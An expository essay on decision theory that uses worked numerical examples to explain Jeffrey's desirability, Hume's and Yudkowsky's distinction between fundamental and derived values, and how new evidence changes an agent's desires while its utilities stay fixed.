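# Desire as expected utility, and whether an agent's fundamental values can be separated from its derived ones

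## Wanting something for itself and wanting it for what it brings

People want some things for their own sake and other things for what they expect those things to bring. Someone with a headache wants it to stop and usually has no further reason. Someone looking for a hammer may want it because she wants to hang a picture and believes a hammer will let her do so. Philosophers call the desire to be free of a headache basic, intrinsic, terminal or fundamental. They call the desire for the hammer derived, because it comes from another desire together with a belief.

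Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims, has tools for making this division exact. On one definition, an agent desires that something be true when it expects the world to be better, by its own standards, given that the thing is true than given that it is false. The agent's expectations depend on its beliefs, so most of what it wants does too. This makes it unclear whether any part of wanting is independent of belief, and what it would take to find such a part.

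### Propositions and credence

Wolfgang Schwarz, in his lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, argues that the object of a desire is a way the world might be, even when it seems to be a thing, such as a cup of tea, a hammer or a larger flat. Someone who wants tea wants to drink it, and owning a cup of tea locked in a safe would not satisfy her desire. Philosophers call a way the world might be a proposition, and in this theory belief and desire are attitudes to the same propositions. For example, one can both believe that it will rain tomorrow and want it to.

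Two sentences can express the same proposition, as Schwarz points out with "It is 10°C in Edinburgh" and "It is 50°F in Edinburgh". Most propositions leave a lot open, since it could be 10°C with or without wind. A possible world is a complete way for things to be, with every such detail settled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, the received view is that a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. If only the results of two dice matter, there are 36 worlds, one for each pair of numbers, and the proposition that both dice land below 4 is a set of nine of them.

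An agent's credence in a proposition, written P, is its degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. A Bayesian agent's credences obey the axioms of probability, so a logically necessary proposition gets 1, and when A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in each. An agent who thinks all 36 dice worlds equally likely must therefore have a credence of 9/36, or a quarter, that both dice land below 4. Two agents can have different credences about the same dice, and neither credence is a claim about how often such dice land on six.

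Wanting a hammer involves thinking about what would be true if one had it, which the theory represents with conditional credence. The credence in A given B is P(A and B) divided by P(B), as long as P(B) is above zero. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will be windy tomorrow and 0.2 that it will be windy and snow. Her credence in snow given wind is 0.2/0.6, or one third. This is the share of her credence in windy worlds that goes to worlds where it also snows.

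### Utility and expectation

Utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. Until the early twentieth century, most writers took utility to be a psychological quantity, often pleasure minus pain, and many people still use the word for welfare. Schwarz uses it for whatever moves the agent, and decision theory needs this wider sense. For example, a soldier may choose a painful death to save her comrades. Her choice fits her aims, so someone who thinks her foolish is criticising those aims. If utility meant pleasure or welfare, the theory would wrongly describe her as bad at pursuing what she wants.

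Utility in this sense includes bodily cravings, moral commitments, terror, love, and motives the agent is unaware of. It also includes the sense of duty that gets someone out of bed when she would say she has no desire to get up. One number has to cover all of this because the agent makes a single choice, and cannot pick one act on moral grounds and another on emotional grounds. Describing someone's desires with this number does not endorse them. A person whose partner manipulates her may act exactly in line with her desires, and we can still say she ought to have had different ones.

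The everyday idea of desire includes more than decision theory's does. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, Nora, who desires tea, tends to make herself a cup, feels the urge for one if she has to wait, and finds her thoughts turning to it. Decision theory keeps mainly the link with action. Philip Pettit's *Desire* (1998) describes an account of this kind, which identifies desire by its role, alongside belief, in producing action, whatever it feels like.

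Expected utility combines an agent's beliefs and utilities by averaging the utilities of the possible outcomes, giving more weight to the more probable ones. Schwarz gives the example of someone who finds a mushroom and has a credence of 0.8 that it is a harmless paddy straw and 0.2 that it is a deadly death cap. She assigns a utility of +1 to a good meal, −100 to death, and −1 to going hungry. The expected utility of eating the mushroom is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2. The expected utility of leaving it is −1, so she should leave it.

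If her utilities stay the same but she grows more confident that the mushroom is harmless, eating it will have the higher expected utility once her credence that it is a paddy straw passes 99/101, or about 98 per cent. She will then want to eat the mushroom instead of leaving it alone, although she fears death and dislikes hunger exactly as much as before.

### Hume on belief and desire

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the best-known defence of the idea that some desires stand apart from belief. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reason finds out what causes what, and such knowledge does not move a person who is indifferent to both the cause and the effect. He also argued that a passion cannot conflict with reason, because only something that represents the world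 can be false, and in his view a passion represents nothing. Being angry no more refers to some other object than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. People call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when they choose means that will not secure their end, but Hume held that in both cases the mistake lies in the judgment. He notoriously concluded that a man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not go against reason.

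Hume knew that many desires change with belief. He might long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and stop longing for it once someone convinced him that it was not. He might will an action as a means to some good, and stop caring about the action once he learned that it had no such effect. He wants the fruit under a false description, not as a means to some later purpose. Derived desires therefore include more than instrumental ones, which are desires for means. Schwarz makes the same point about disjunctions. A person's desire to have a picnic in one of two convenient parks derives from what they think of each park, but having it in one or the other is not a means to having it in either particular park.

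Hume's premise that desires are not about anything looks weak. A desire for tea does seem to be about something, and a theory in which propositions are the objects of desire has to say so. But his conclusion doesn't need the premise. Beliefs concern what the world is like, and desires concern what one wants it to be like. Two people could agree on either and disagree on the other. Philosophers often describe this difference in terms of direction of fit. PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* explains that a belief has the function of matching the world, and a desire has the function of getting the world to match it. Not everyone accepts so clean a split, and besire theorists dispute the related claim that motivation always requires a desire.

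Hume gave a second argument in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to keep his health. Asked why he wants health, he replies that sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason. He might instead have said that he needs health for his work, work for money, and money for pleasure, and the questions would have stopped there. Since such a chain of reasons cannot go on for ever, Hume concluded, "Something must be desirable on its own account".

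The argument makes it plausible that people have ends, provided that their reasons don't run in a circle, as they would if someone wanted health for work, work for money and money for health. It gives less support to the claim that those ends are independent of belief, because a desire for which a person can give no further reason may still change when their beliefs do. For example, a man may be unable to give any reason for hating pain and still hate it less after he comes to believe something new about it.

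### Yudkowsky's two types of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, gave the same distinction a more mathematical form in his 2007 blog post *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. He began by observing that English uses one word, "want", for both kinds of desire. In his example, he wants his sister to survive pneumonia and also wants to give her penicillin, but he would fight to keep the drug away from her if he thought it would kill her.

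Yudkowsky then described a simple decision system made of possible outcomes, possible actions, a utility for each outcome, and a probability for each outcome given each action. His sister living has utility 1 and her dying has utility 0. She lives with probability 0.9 if he gives her penicillin and 0.3 if he does not, so those are also the expected utilities of the two actions. If he came to believe the reverse about penicillin, the two expected utilities would swap, but the utilities of the outcomes would stay the same. Although both are numbers, utility is a property of outcomes and expected utility is a property of actions. Yudkowsky compared confusing them to a type error in a computer program, where the programmer supplies one kind of data in place of another.

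He used the point against a familiar argument that everyone is selfish. A philosopher claims that a mother helps her son only for the happiness it gives her. When told of a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher answers that she must have attached a feeling of importance to that decision. This reply switches from the utility of outcomes to the expected utility of an action. We can't tell which outcomes the mother cared about from the fact that she ranked the action highest, and her son's survival may have been one of them.

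Yudkowsky would not save his sister if doing so caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, but his wish to save her still seems terminal. On a loose reading it would not be terminal, because it depends on its consequences. The formal version avoids this problem by treating "she recovers and the Earth is swallowed" as a separate outcome with its own utility. An outcome must then include everything the agent cares about, so "my sister lives" no longer qualifies on its own. How much he wants her to live depends partly on what he thinks will come with it.

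Another way to distinguish terminal from instrumental value is to assign terminal value to single events. The LessWrong wiki entry *terminal vs instrumental* describes reality as a web of causes and effects in which one can usually assess an event's terminal value without looking at what comes later. An event's instrumental value depends on its real or expected future. This is closer to how people talk about what they care about, but it leaves open how the values of separate events combine and whether an event can have a fixed value whatever else happens.

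### Three questions about the division

Nearly every desire a person could name is like the wish for the sister to live. Its object leaves other matters open, and its strength depends on what the person believes about them. Even the wish to be free of pain can depend on belief in this way. Schwarz describes someone who cares about two things, being free of pain and being admired. The more firmly she believes that people will admire her if she is in pain, the less she minds the prospect of pain. This raises the question of what, if anything, reflects a person's values alone.

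Three questions are easy to confuse here, and they may have different answers. The first is whether the division is coherent as a definition. To show that it is, one must define a kind of value without mentioning credences, and show that any values of that kind could be combined with any credences. Schwarz thinks the utilities of complete outcomes pass this test, where a complete outcome is one that settles everything the agent cares about. Whether he is right does not depend on facts about human psychology.

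A separate question is whether anyone could recover the division from an agent's preferences. The usual method measures utility with lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* traces it to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and you are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has 0.75. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok has 4. The choice of scale is arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and only the relative distances between utilities are meaningful.

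The lottery has known chances, but in ordinary life an observer knows neither the agent's credences nor its utilities and has to work out both from the same preferences. Even a clear definition may not help with that, just as knowing what length and width are doesn't tell someone whether a floor of twelve square metres measures three by four or two by six. The observer needs further assumptions, and Ramsey's was a large one. Richard Bradley notes in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* that Ramsey's method of measuring belief and desire presupposes that people choose whatever has the best expected consequences given their beliefs, a theory that Ramsey himself called only "a useful approximation to the truth".

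Preferences alone cannot show whether real agents separate their fundamental values from their derived ones. A table listing a choice for every possible situation could exactly match the choices of an expected-utility maximiser without storing any credences or utilities. Yudkowsky himself feared that the human brain does not keep the two types of value strictly apart. For example, "We should ban guns" and "We should save lives" do not feel like different kinds of conviction, though for most people the first depends on a belief about what guns do. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Terminal Value* says that nobody knows how well the concept of a terminal value applies to living things.

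*'Theories of Values' and 'Theories of Agents'*, a dialogue published on LessWrong, raises a sharper doubt. One speaker complains that people infer an agent's values from its choices and then cite those values to explain the same choices. The speaker also suggests that beliefs and values are the same type of thing, so every change of belief is also a change of value, though often too small to notice. The participants describe much of their conversation as creative speculation and report no evidence about brains. If the suggestion were correct, it would count against the division between fundamental and derived values as a description of real agents, but it would not affect the definition.

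## The expected utility of a proposition

Testing whether some values are independent of belief requires an exact account of how the others depend on it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker offered one in 1965, and Jeffrey set it out in his book *The Logic of Decision*. In most decision theories, an agent chooses an act, which leads to an outcome that depends on the state of the world. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and choosing an act means deciding to make a proposition true. The theory therefore also covers desires about things the agent cannot affect. As Jeffrey points out in *Decision*, you can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one even though you know you can't change the weather.

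### Jeffrey's definition

The desirability of a proposition A is the expected utility of the world given that A is true:

Des(A) = Σ P(w | A) × u(w)

The sum runs over all possible worlds w, u(w) is the utility of w, and the vertical bar means "given". Worlds where A is false get zero weight, so Des(A) is the average utility of the worlds where A is true, weighted by their probability given A. An agent desires A when Des(A) is higher than Des(not-A).

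Schwarz's notes describe a person who cares only about being free of pain and being admired. If we treat both as all-or-nothing, only four combinations matter to her, so we can treat each combination as a single world. The utilities below are Schwarz's, and the credences are added for illustration.

| Outcome | Utility | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| In pain and admired | 1 | 0.1 |
| Free of pain and admired | 5 | 0.3 |
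| In pain and not admired | −5 | 0.2 |
| Free of pain and not admired | 0 | 0.4 |

Her credence that she will be in pain is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Given that she is in pain, the probability that people admire her is 0.1/0.3, or one third, and the probability that they don't is two thirds. So Des(pain) = 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−5) = −3. The same method gives Des(no pain) = 3/7 × 5 + 4/7 × 0, which is about 2.14, so she wants to be free of pain.

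Someone else with exactly these utilities could want to be in pain if her credences were different. Suppose her credence is 0.3 that she will be in pain and admired, 0.1 that she will be free of pain and admired, and 0.6 that she will have neither pain nor admiration. She is sure that pain would bring admiration, so Des(pain) is 1. Freedom from pain would probably not, so Des(no pain) is only 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

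### Why desirabilities average

Desirabilities don't add up as probabilities do. In Schwarz's picnic example, the two convenient parks are Alder Park and Buckeye Park, and the picnic could also take place in Cedar Park, which is not convenient. If desirabilities added, you would be twice as pleased to hear that the picnic will be in Alder or Buckeye as to hear that it will be in Alder. Jeffrey's axiom replaces the sum with a weighted average. If A and B are incompatible and P(A or B) is above zero, then:

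Des(A or B) = Des(A) × P(A | A or B) + Des(B) × P(B | A or B)

The axiom follows from the definition because every world in which "A or B" is true belongs to exactly one of the two propositions, so the sum over worlds splits into two parts, one for each. It also follows that the desirability of "A or B" is never higher than that of the better proposition or lower than that of the worse one.

The weights are conditional on "A or B" because an improbable proposition can still be very desirable. Suppose Alder Park has a desirability of 10 and Buckeye Park 6, but you are almost certain that the picnic will be in Cedar Park, with credences of 0.03 for Alder, 0.01 for Buckeye and 0.96 for Cedar. Weighting by these unconditional credences would give "Alder or Buckeye" a desirability of 0.36, far below that of either park. Conditional on "Alder or Buckeye", Alder has a probability of 0.75 and Buckeye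 0.25, so the desirability is 9, which is closer to Alder's because Alder is more likely.

The axiom also applies to longer lists. A partition is a set of propositions exactly one of which must be true. If S1 to Sn form a partition, and P(A) is above zero, then:

Des(A) = Des(A and S1) × P(S1 | A) + … + Des(A and Sn) × P(Sn | A)

With this version we can calculate a desirability without considering individual possible worlds. Zyglewicz, in *Wanting is Not Expected Utility*, describes Susan, who is considering buying home insurance for $50. She has a credence of 0.01 that a fire will do $100,000 of damage, all of which the insurance would cover. If we measure utility in dollars, buying has a desirability of −50 whether or not there is a fire. Not buying has a desirability of 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (−100,000) = −1,000. (Zyglewicz gives −100, a slip that doesn't affect the comparison.) Susan wants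 to buy insurance, although the best outcome would be to not buy it and have no fire. An account of desire based only on the best possibility would not explain this.

### The neutral point

A tautology, T, is a proposition that is true in every possible world, such as "it will either rain or not rain". Its desirability is the average utility of all worlds, weighted by credence. For the person who cares about pain and admiration, Des(T) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. This is how well she expects things to go overall.

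Since either A or not-A must be true, Jeffrey's axiom makes Des(T) an average of Des(A) and Des(not-A). It lies between them whenever they differ and neither A nor not-A has a credence of zero. A proposition is therefore better than its negation exactly when it is better than T, so an agent wants a proposition to be true if its desirability is above Des(T) and false if it is below. In the example, Des(T) is 0.6, freedom from pain is above it at 2.14, and pain is below it at −3.

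Giving a tautology a desirability may seem odd, because nobody wonders how much they want it to rain or not rain. Schwarz considers leaving its desirability undefined, which he thinks fits common sense, but finds a neutral value more convenient. Jeffrey set Des(T) to zero, so that good news has a positive desirability and bad news a negative one. In the example, this means subtracting 0.6 from every utility, which changes no preferences. In *A note on the scaling of desirability*, Schwarz warns against drawing substantive conclusions from this choice. When an agent's credences change, Des(T) usually changes too, so one can keep the utilities of worlds fixed or keep Des(T) at zero, but not both. The figures here keep the utilities fixed.

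Propositions that an agent is certain of are also neutral, even if they could have been false. If P(A) is 1, supposing A changes none of the agent's credences, so Des(A) equals Des(T). A mother who is certain that her son is safe would therefore be neutral about his safety, though this sounds wrong. Her overall expectation already includes his safety, so it is higher than it would be if she had doubts, and hearing again that he is safe would not raise it further. More awkwardly, Des(not-A) is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by a credence of zero.

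This matters for someone who has already made a decision. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of his 1999 book, James Joyce describes critics who complained that in Jeffrey's theory, becoming sure of one's favourite option turns a preference for it into indifference. Jeffrey replied that the agent can compare her overall expectation before she made up her mind with her expectation afterwards, and see that she is better off. Joyce accepts this reply but thinks it is incomplete, because someone who is sure she will do A may still want to say that B would have been better than C, and she can't if both have a credence of zero. He therefore treats conditional credence as basic instead of defining it by division, so that an agent can have credences given something she is sure is false.

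### How strong is a desire?

Whether an agent desires A depends on a comparison, but desires also differ in strength, which the theory can measure in several ways. The table shows four of these measures for the original example.

| A | P(A) | Des(A) | Des(A) − Des(not-A) | Des(A) − Des(T) | P(A) × Des(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In pain | 0.3 | −3 | −5.14 | −3.6 | −0.9 |
| Free of pain | 0.7 | 2.14 | 5.14 | 1.54 | 1.5 |
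| Admired | 0.4 | 4 | 5.67 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Free of pain and admired | 0.3 | 5 | 6.29 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Not both in pain and unadmired | 0.8 | 2 | 7 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Des(A) is enough to rank propositions, but the number means little by itself because the zero of the utility scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every utility would change Des(pain) from −3 to 7.

Subtracting Des(T) solves this problem, because the added 10 cancels out. The result measures how good the news would be if she learned that A was true. It depends heavily on how likely she already thought A was, as this identity makes clear:

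Des(A) − Des(T) = P(not-A) × (Des(A) − Des(not-A))

A mother who is almost certain that her son is safe would gain very little from hearing it confirmed. But it matters a great deal to her whether he is safe, and if A is the proposition that he is, Des(A) − Des(not-A) measures how much. This difference stays the same when A becomes more or less probable, as long as her credences given A and given not-A do not change.

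The two differences always agree on whether she desires A, but they can disagree about which of two desires is stronger. In the table, the worst outcome is being both in pain and unadmired, which has a utility of −5. Learning that she will escape it would be much less good news than learning that she will be both free of pain and admired, because she already has a credence of 0.8 that she will escape it. But more depends on whether she escapes it, because the alternative is so bad. The difference between A and not-A seems closer to what people usually mean by the strength of a desire, since someone can want very much to keep what she is confident of keeping.

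An agent's preference between two propositions doesn't settle how he ranks their negations. Jeffrey's example is someone who would choose death before dishonour and intends to kill himself if he is dishonoured. He has a credence of 0.33 in each of three possibilities for tomorrow: being dead and dishonoured, with utility 0; being dead but not dishonoured, with utility 1; and being neither, with utility 10. He has a credence of only 0.01 in living with dishonour, with utility −100. Death then has a desirability of 0.5 and dishonour −2.9, so he prefers death. But he also prefers not being dead, at 6.8, to not being dishonoured, at 5.5. This is because if he is alive tomorrow, he has almost certainly avoided dishonour, but if he has avoided dishonour, there is still an even chance that he is dead.

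The last column multiplies desirability by credence. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, a talk named after Jeffrey's book, called this product discounted desirability. Its mathematical advantage is that it adds up as probabilities do, so when A and B are incompatible, the value of "A or B" is the sum of their values. But it is a poor measure of how strong a desire is. By this measure, someone who longs to win a lottery barely wants to win it, because winning is so improbable. The ranking also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point. In the table, being free of pain ties at 1.5 with being both free of pain and admired, but if every utility were 10 higher, their values would be 8.5 and 4.5. Setting Des(T) to zero removes the arbitrariness and always gives A and not-A equal and opposite values, such as −1.08 for pain and 1.08 for its absence, but it doesn't solve the lottery problem.

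### Combining desires

In this theory, someone can desire A and B together without desiring A. The person in the example desires to be in pain and admired, because that combination has a utility of 1, which is above the neutral point of 0.6. But being in pain has a desirability of −3, because she expects it would probably come without admiration, so she doesn't desire it. In *Desiderative Lockeanism*, Phillips-Brown discusses the more familiar example of Pete, who wants to die peacefully but does not want to die.

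Desiring A and desiring B also doesn't imply desiring both together. Suppose either of two medicines would cure your headache, but taking both would make you ill. Taking only one has a utility of 10, taking neither 0, and taking both −10. You have a credence of 0.25 that you will take only the first, 0.25 that you will take only the second, and 0.05 that you will take both. Taking the first medicine has a desirability of about 6.7, and not taking it about 3.6, so you desire to take it. By the same reasoning you desire to take the second, but you don't desire to take both.

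Kyle Blumberg and John Hawthorne regard a similar failure with "or" as a serious problem for the theory. If Bill wants Ann to come and wants Carol to come, they argue, it follows that he wants Ann or Carol to come. Schwarz replies in *Blumberg and Hawthorne on weakening desire* with an example of two lotteries, each with one prize of $1 million. One has ten thousand tickets and the other has a million. Someone gives you a ticket, and you don't know which lottery it is from, but you would rather it came from the smaller one. The winning ticket in the larger lottery can be paired with any losing ticket from that lottery. For each such pair, you want your ticket to be one of the two, because you would then have an even chance of winning $1 million. But if your ticket is in one pair or another, that just means it is from the larger lottery, which you didn't want.

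The pairs all contain the same winning ticket, so they overlap, and Jeffrey's axiom doesn't apply to them. Blumberg and Hawthorne's inference holds for incompatible propositions, because an average of two values above the neutral point is also above it.

Blumberg and Hawthorne also object that the theory makes wants too sensitive to credence. In their example, you have won a trip to Paris, Berlin or Rio and like Paris best, so they say you clearly want to go to Europe. Schwarz adds to the example that enemies in Berlin will kill you if you go there, and that a coin toss will decide your destination: Rio for heads, Berlin for tails, and Paris only if the coin lands on its edge. You would now give everything you have to be sent to Rio. It is hard to insist that you still want to go to Europe, so this sensitivity to credence looks correct.

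### Desirability and the word "want"

The definition may not match every ordinary use of "want". In *What does decision theory have to do with wanting?* (2021), Phillips-Brown imagines a kidnapper who forces you either to shoot one of two people or to let both be shot. Shooting one is better than not shooting, so by Jeffrey's definition you desire to shoot, although you would naturally say that you don't want to. A severely depressed person may want nothing and still think some things are worse than others. A parent may also seem to want her daughter to take over the family business and to want her not to, which would be impossible if wanting something meant ranking it above its negation.

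Phillips-Brown concludes that wanting something means finding it good enough, where the standard depends on the conversation. The neutral point Des(T) could serve as the standard, as the linguist Robert van Rooij suggested, but it would give the same answer about the shooting as comparing it with not shooting, so getting a different answer requires a different standard. These cases limit the definition as an account of the English word "want", but not as an account of what an agent favours overall, which is the sense that matters for how belief and value combine.

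Other examples show how much ordinary talk of wanting relies on unstated beliefs. Phillips-Brown describes Mo, a runner who loves to win fairly but would rather lose than win by cheating. Mo knows that he can win his next race only by cheating. One can truly say both that of course he wants to win and that he doesn't want to win this race. Winning has low desirability for him because he expects that if he won, he would have cheated. People who say that of course he wants to win are thinking of a fair win, which he considers very unlikely.

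Sometimes we describe what an agent wants using beliefs that aren't the agent's own. In one of Zyglewicz's cases, Susan is waiting for a train to the Empire State Building without knowing that the trains have stopped running. A subway worker can say that Susan wants to take a cab, which combines her aims with the worker's knowledge. To explain why she is on the platform, the worker would say that she wants to take the train. Ethan Jerzak has proposed that the speaker's credences always determine what someone literally wants, and Zyglewicz argues against him. Des(A) uses the agent's own credences, so it matches the report that Susan wants to take the train.

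### Reading credence off desirability

So far, credences and utilities have gone in and desirabilities have come out. One can also work backwards. By Jeffrey's axiom:

Des(T) = P(A) × Des(A) + (1 − P(A)) × Des(not-A)

Solving for P(A) gives:

P(A) = (Des(T) − Des(not-A)) / (Des(A) − Des(not-A))

For pain, this is (0.6 − 2.14) / (−3 − 2.14) = −1.54 / −5.14 = 0.3, which is the credence she started with. If the three desirabilities are points on a line, the credence in A is the fraction of the distance from Des(not-A) to Des(A) at which Des(T) lies. The more confident the agent is of A, the closer her overall expectation, Des(T), is to Des(A). The choice of zero and unit for utility makes no difference, since the formula is a ratio of two distances.

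The formula fails when Des(A) equals Des(not-A), because both distances are then zero. For example, if an agent doesn't care whether the number of stars is odd, her desirabilities for that proposition and its negation don't determine how likely she thinks it is. The formula also assumes that the desirabilities are known numbers, but preferences alone don't fix those numbers.

Anyone who knew all of the agent's desirabilities could work out nearly everything she believes. Schwarz argues that this does not refute Hume's idea that belief and desire are independent. The desirability of pain was calculated partly from her credence that people would admire her if she were in pain, so the formula only recovers something that went into the calculation. The utilities of the four outcomes alone would not be enough to work out any of her credences. Hume's claim was about basic desires, and refuting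 it would require a different argument.

### News and causes

A proposition can have high desirability because it is evidence of something good, even if it does nothing to cause the good thing. Causal decision theorists object that Des(A) therefore measures how welcome the news of A would be, which can differ from how good it would be to make A true.

Jeffrey illustrated the problem with the statistician R. A. Fisher's suggestion in the 1950s that smoking might not cause lung cancer, and that a gene might incline people both to smoke and to develop the disease. Suppose a smoker believes this and has a credence of 0.3 that he has the bad version of the gene. People with the bad version continue smoking with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2. For people with the good version, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01. Given his version of the gene, whether he smokes makes no difference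 to whether he gets cancer. But his credence that he will get cancer is 0.093 given that he continues and 0.025 given that he quits, because continuing is a sign of the bad gene.

Let his utilities be 100 for continuing without cancer, 95 for quitting without cancer, 1 for continuing with cancer and 0 for quitting with cancer. Quitting then has a desirability of about 92.6 and continuing about 90.8, which matches the gap of 1.8 that Jeffrey gives. Quitting is therefore the better news, but on Fisher's hypothesis it would not improve his health, and he would lose the pleasure of smoking.

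Several philosophers responded by changing how the agent supposes that A is true. In the version by Brian Skyrms that Jeffrey liked best, the agent calculates the desirability of an act under each hypothesis about what causes what, then averages the results, weighted by its present credences in the hypotheses. If the smoker has the bad gene, continuing has a desirability of 80.2 and quitting has 76. If he has the good gene, the figures are 99.0 and 94.1. Weighting these by his credences of 0.3 and 0.7 gives about 93.4 for continuing and 88.6 for quitting. He should continue, because the calculation no longer treats his choice as evidence about his genes.

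Jeffrey agreed that quitting would be foolish for someone who believed Fisher, but he denied that the smoker faces a real decision. In an ordinary decision, he argued, the probability of each consequence given each act stays fixed while the agent deliberates, but the smoker's probabilities change as he becomes surer which gene he has. The probabilities of cancer given smoking and given quitting both approach 0.2 or both approach 0.01, and continuing to smoke is more desirable in either case. In Jeffrey's view, such a person is finding out what he is already disposed to do. This reply protects Des(A) as a guide to choice only by excluding the cases where it fails, which Jeffrey had earlier accepted as genuine decisions.

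The objection has less force against Des(A) as a measure of desire. The smoker can hope to find that he is one of the people who quit, since that would be a sign of the good gene, and Jeffrey's definition describes this hope. He can still see no point in quitting, because his reasons for acting are those the causal version describes.

Schwarz writes the causal version in the same form as Jeffrey's definition, with P(w // A) for the probability that w would be the case if A were true:

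Cho(A) = Σ P(w // A) × u(w)

Cho stands for choiceworthiness. Both formulas use the same utilities for worlds, so Joyce argued that the two sides disagree about the standpoint from which an agent should evaluate an act and do not have rival theories of value. If Joyce is right, the smoker can switch formulas without changing what he ultimately cares about. Only the beliefs that turn his utilities into a preference for smoking or quitting change.

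## How the prior and experience change what an agent desires

A person's desires often change while what they ultimately care about stays the same. In an exercise in Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, you want an invitation to a party until you hear that Bob will be there, and you want one again when you hear there will be free beer. You may have liked beer and disliked Bob all along, and changed only your beliefs about what the party would be like.

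An agent's present credences depend on its prior, the credences it had before an experience, and on the experience itself. Its desires therefore depend on its utilities, its prior and its experience. In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley (2008) uses a similar division to assess the economist Gary Becker's thesis that one fixed set of tastes, shared by everyone, is enough to explain behaviour. In Bradley's simplest model, people's preferences change only because they get new information. A broader model also allows their prior beliefs to change, and the broadest allows their fundamental desires to change as well. We can find out how much beliefs alone can change desires by holding the utilities fixed and varying the prior and the experience.

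### Prior and likelihood

The likelihood of E at a world w, written P(E | w), is how probable the evidence E is if w is the actual world. By Bayes' theorem, an agent who conditionalizes on E ends up with a credence in w of P(w) × P(E | w) / P(E). If we put these credences into Jeffrey's definition, P(E) cancels out, and the new desirability of A, written Des′(A), is:

Des′(A) = Σ P(w) × P(E | w) × u(w) / Σ P(w) × P(E | w)

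Both sums run over the worlds where A is true. Each world's utility is weighted by its prior times its likelihood, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. Multiplying every likelihood by the same number would change nothing, so the evidence affects the result only by being more likely in some worlds than in others.

A possible world settles everything, including whether E is true, so the likelihood of E given a single world is always 1 or 0. Likelihoods can fall between 0 and 1 when we group worlds together, as with the four combinations of pain and admiration. Suppose Ana, the person in that example, gets a letter from a friend. She thinks such a letter is nine times as likely if she will be both in pain and admired as in any of the other three cases. Her credences in being in pain with and without admiration were 0.1 and 0.2, so the letter changes their ratio from 1:2 to 9:2. Des(pain)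 rises from −3 to about −0.09. Des(no pain) stays at 2.14 because the letter is equally likely in both of the outcomes without pain, so Ana still wants to avoid pain, but much less strongly.

### The desirability of A after learning E

When the evidence is a proposition that Ana becomes certain of, there is a shorter formula. Once she has conditionalized on E, her credence in a world given A is the same as her old credence in it given both A and E. Her utilities have not changed, so, as Schwarz shows:

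Des′(A) = Σ P(w | A and E) × u(w) = Des(A and E)

After you learn E, the new desirability of A is the old desirability of A and E together. Before you heard anything about the party, you could have worked out how much you would like to go, to go if Bob were there, and to go if there were both Bob and free beer. Each piece of news only changes which of these combinations you consider. The order of the news makes no difference, because "Bob and beer" is the same proposition as "beer and Bob".

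The same rule can reverse a desire. Suppose Ana learns E, that people will admire her if and only if she is in pain. Only two of her four outcomes are still possible, and conditionalizing doubles her credence in each because her credence in E was 0.5.

| Outcome | Utility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| In pain and admired | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Free of pain and admired | 5 | 0.3 | 0 |
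| In pain and not admired | −5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Free of pain and not admired | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Ana is now certain that people will admire her if she is in pain and won't if she isn't, so Des(pain) has risen from −3 to 1 and Des(no pain) has fallen from 2.14 to 0. She used to want to be free of pain and now wants to be in pain, although her utilities haven't changed. She would still prefer admiration without pain, which has a utility of 5, to admiration with pain, which has a utility of 1, but she no longer thinks she can have it.

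Her overall expectation has changed too. Substituting the tautology T for A in the rule gives Des′(T) = Des(E), so the neutral point moves to the old desirability of whatever the agent has learned. Here it falls from 0.6 to 0.2. E was bad news for Ana because it ruled out both her best and worst outcomes, and she had thought the best more likely than the worst. Bad news lowers the neutral point, so a prospect worth 0.5, which would have slightly disappointed her before, would now be welcome.

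We could instead reset Des(T) to zero after each piece of news. Des(pain) would then be 0.8 and Des(no pain) −0.2, which are still 1 apart. The desirability of E would drop to zero, because E is now certain. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, point out that this does not require any change in how the worlds are ranked. When the utilities are fixed, as they are here, E has a desirability of 0.2 both before and after Ana learns it. This equality is known as Invariance.

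Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, describes two ways a change of belief can affect a desire. Sometimes you change your mind about what the thing you want would lead to. If you learn that red wine lowers the risk of a heart attack and white wine doesn't, you may come to prefer red. In other cases you learn about something that wouldn't be affected by getting what you want. Bradley imagines a friend who sometimes serves lunch outside, whatever the pollen count. Bradley has hay fever, so he hopes to eat indoors until he learns that the pollen count is low, and then he hopes to eat outside. He would enjoy eating outside much more with low pollen, even though doing so doesn't make low pollen any more likely.

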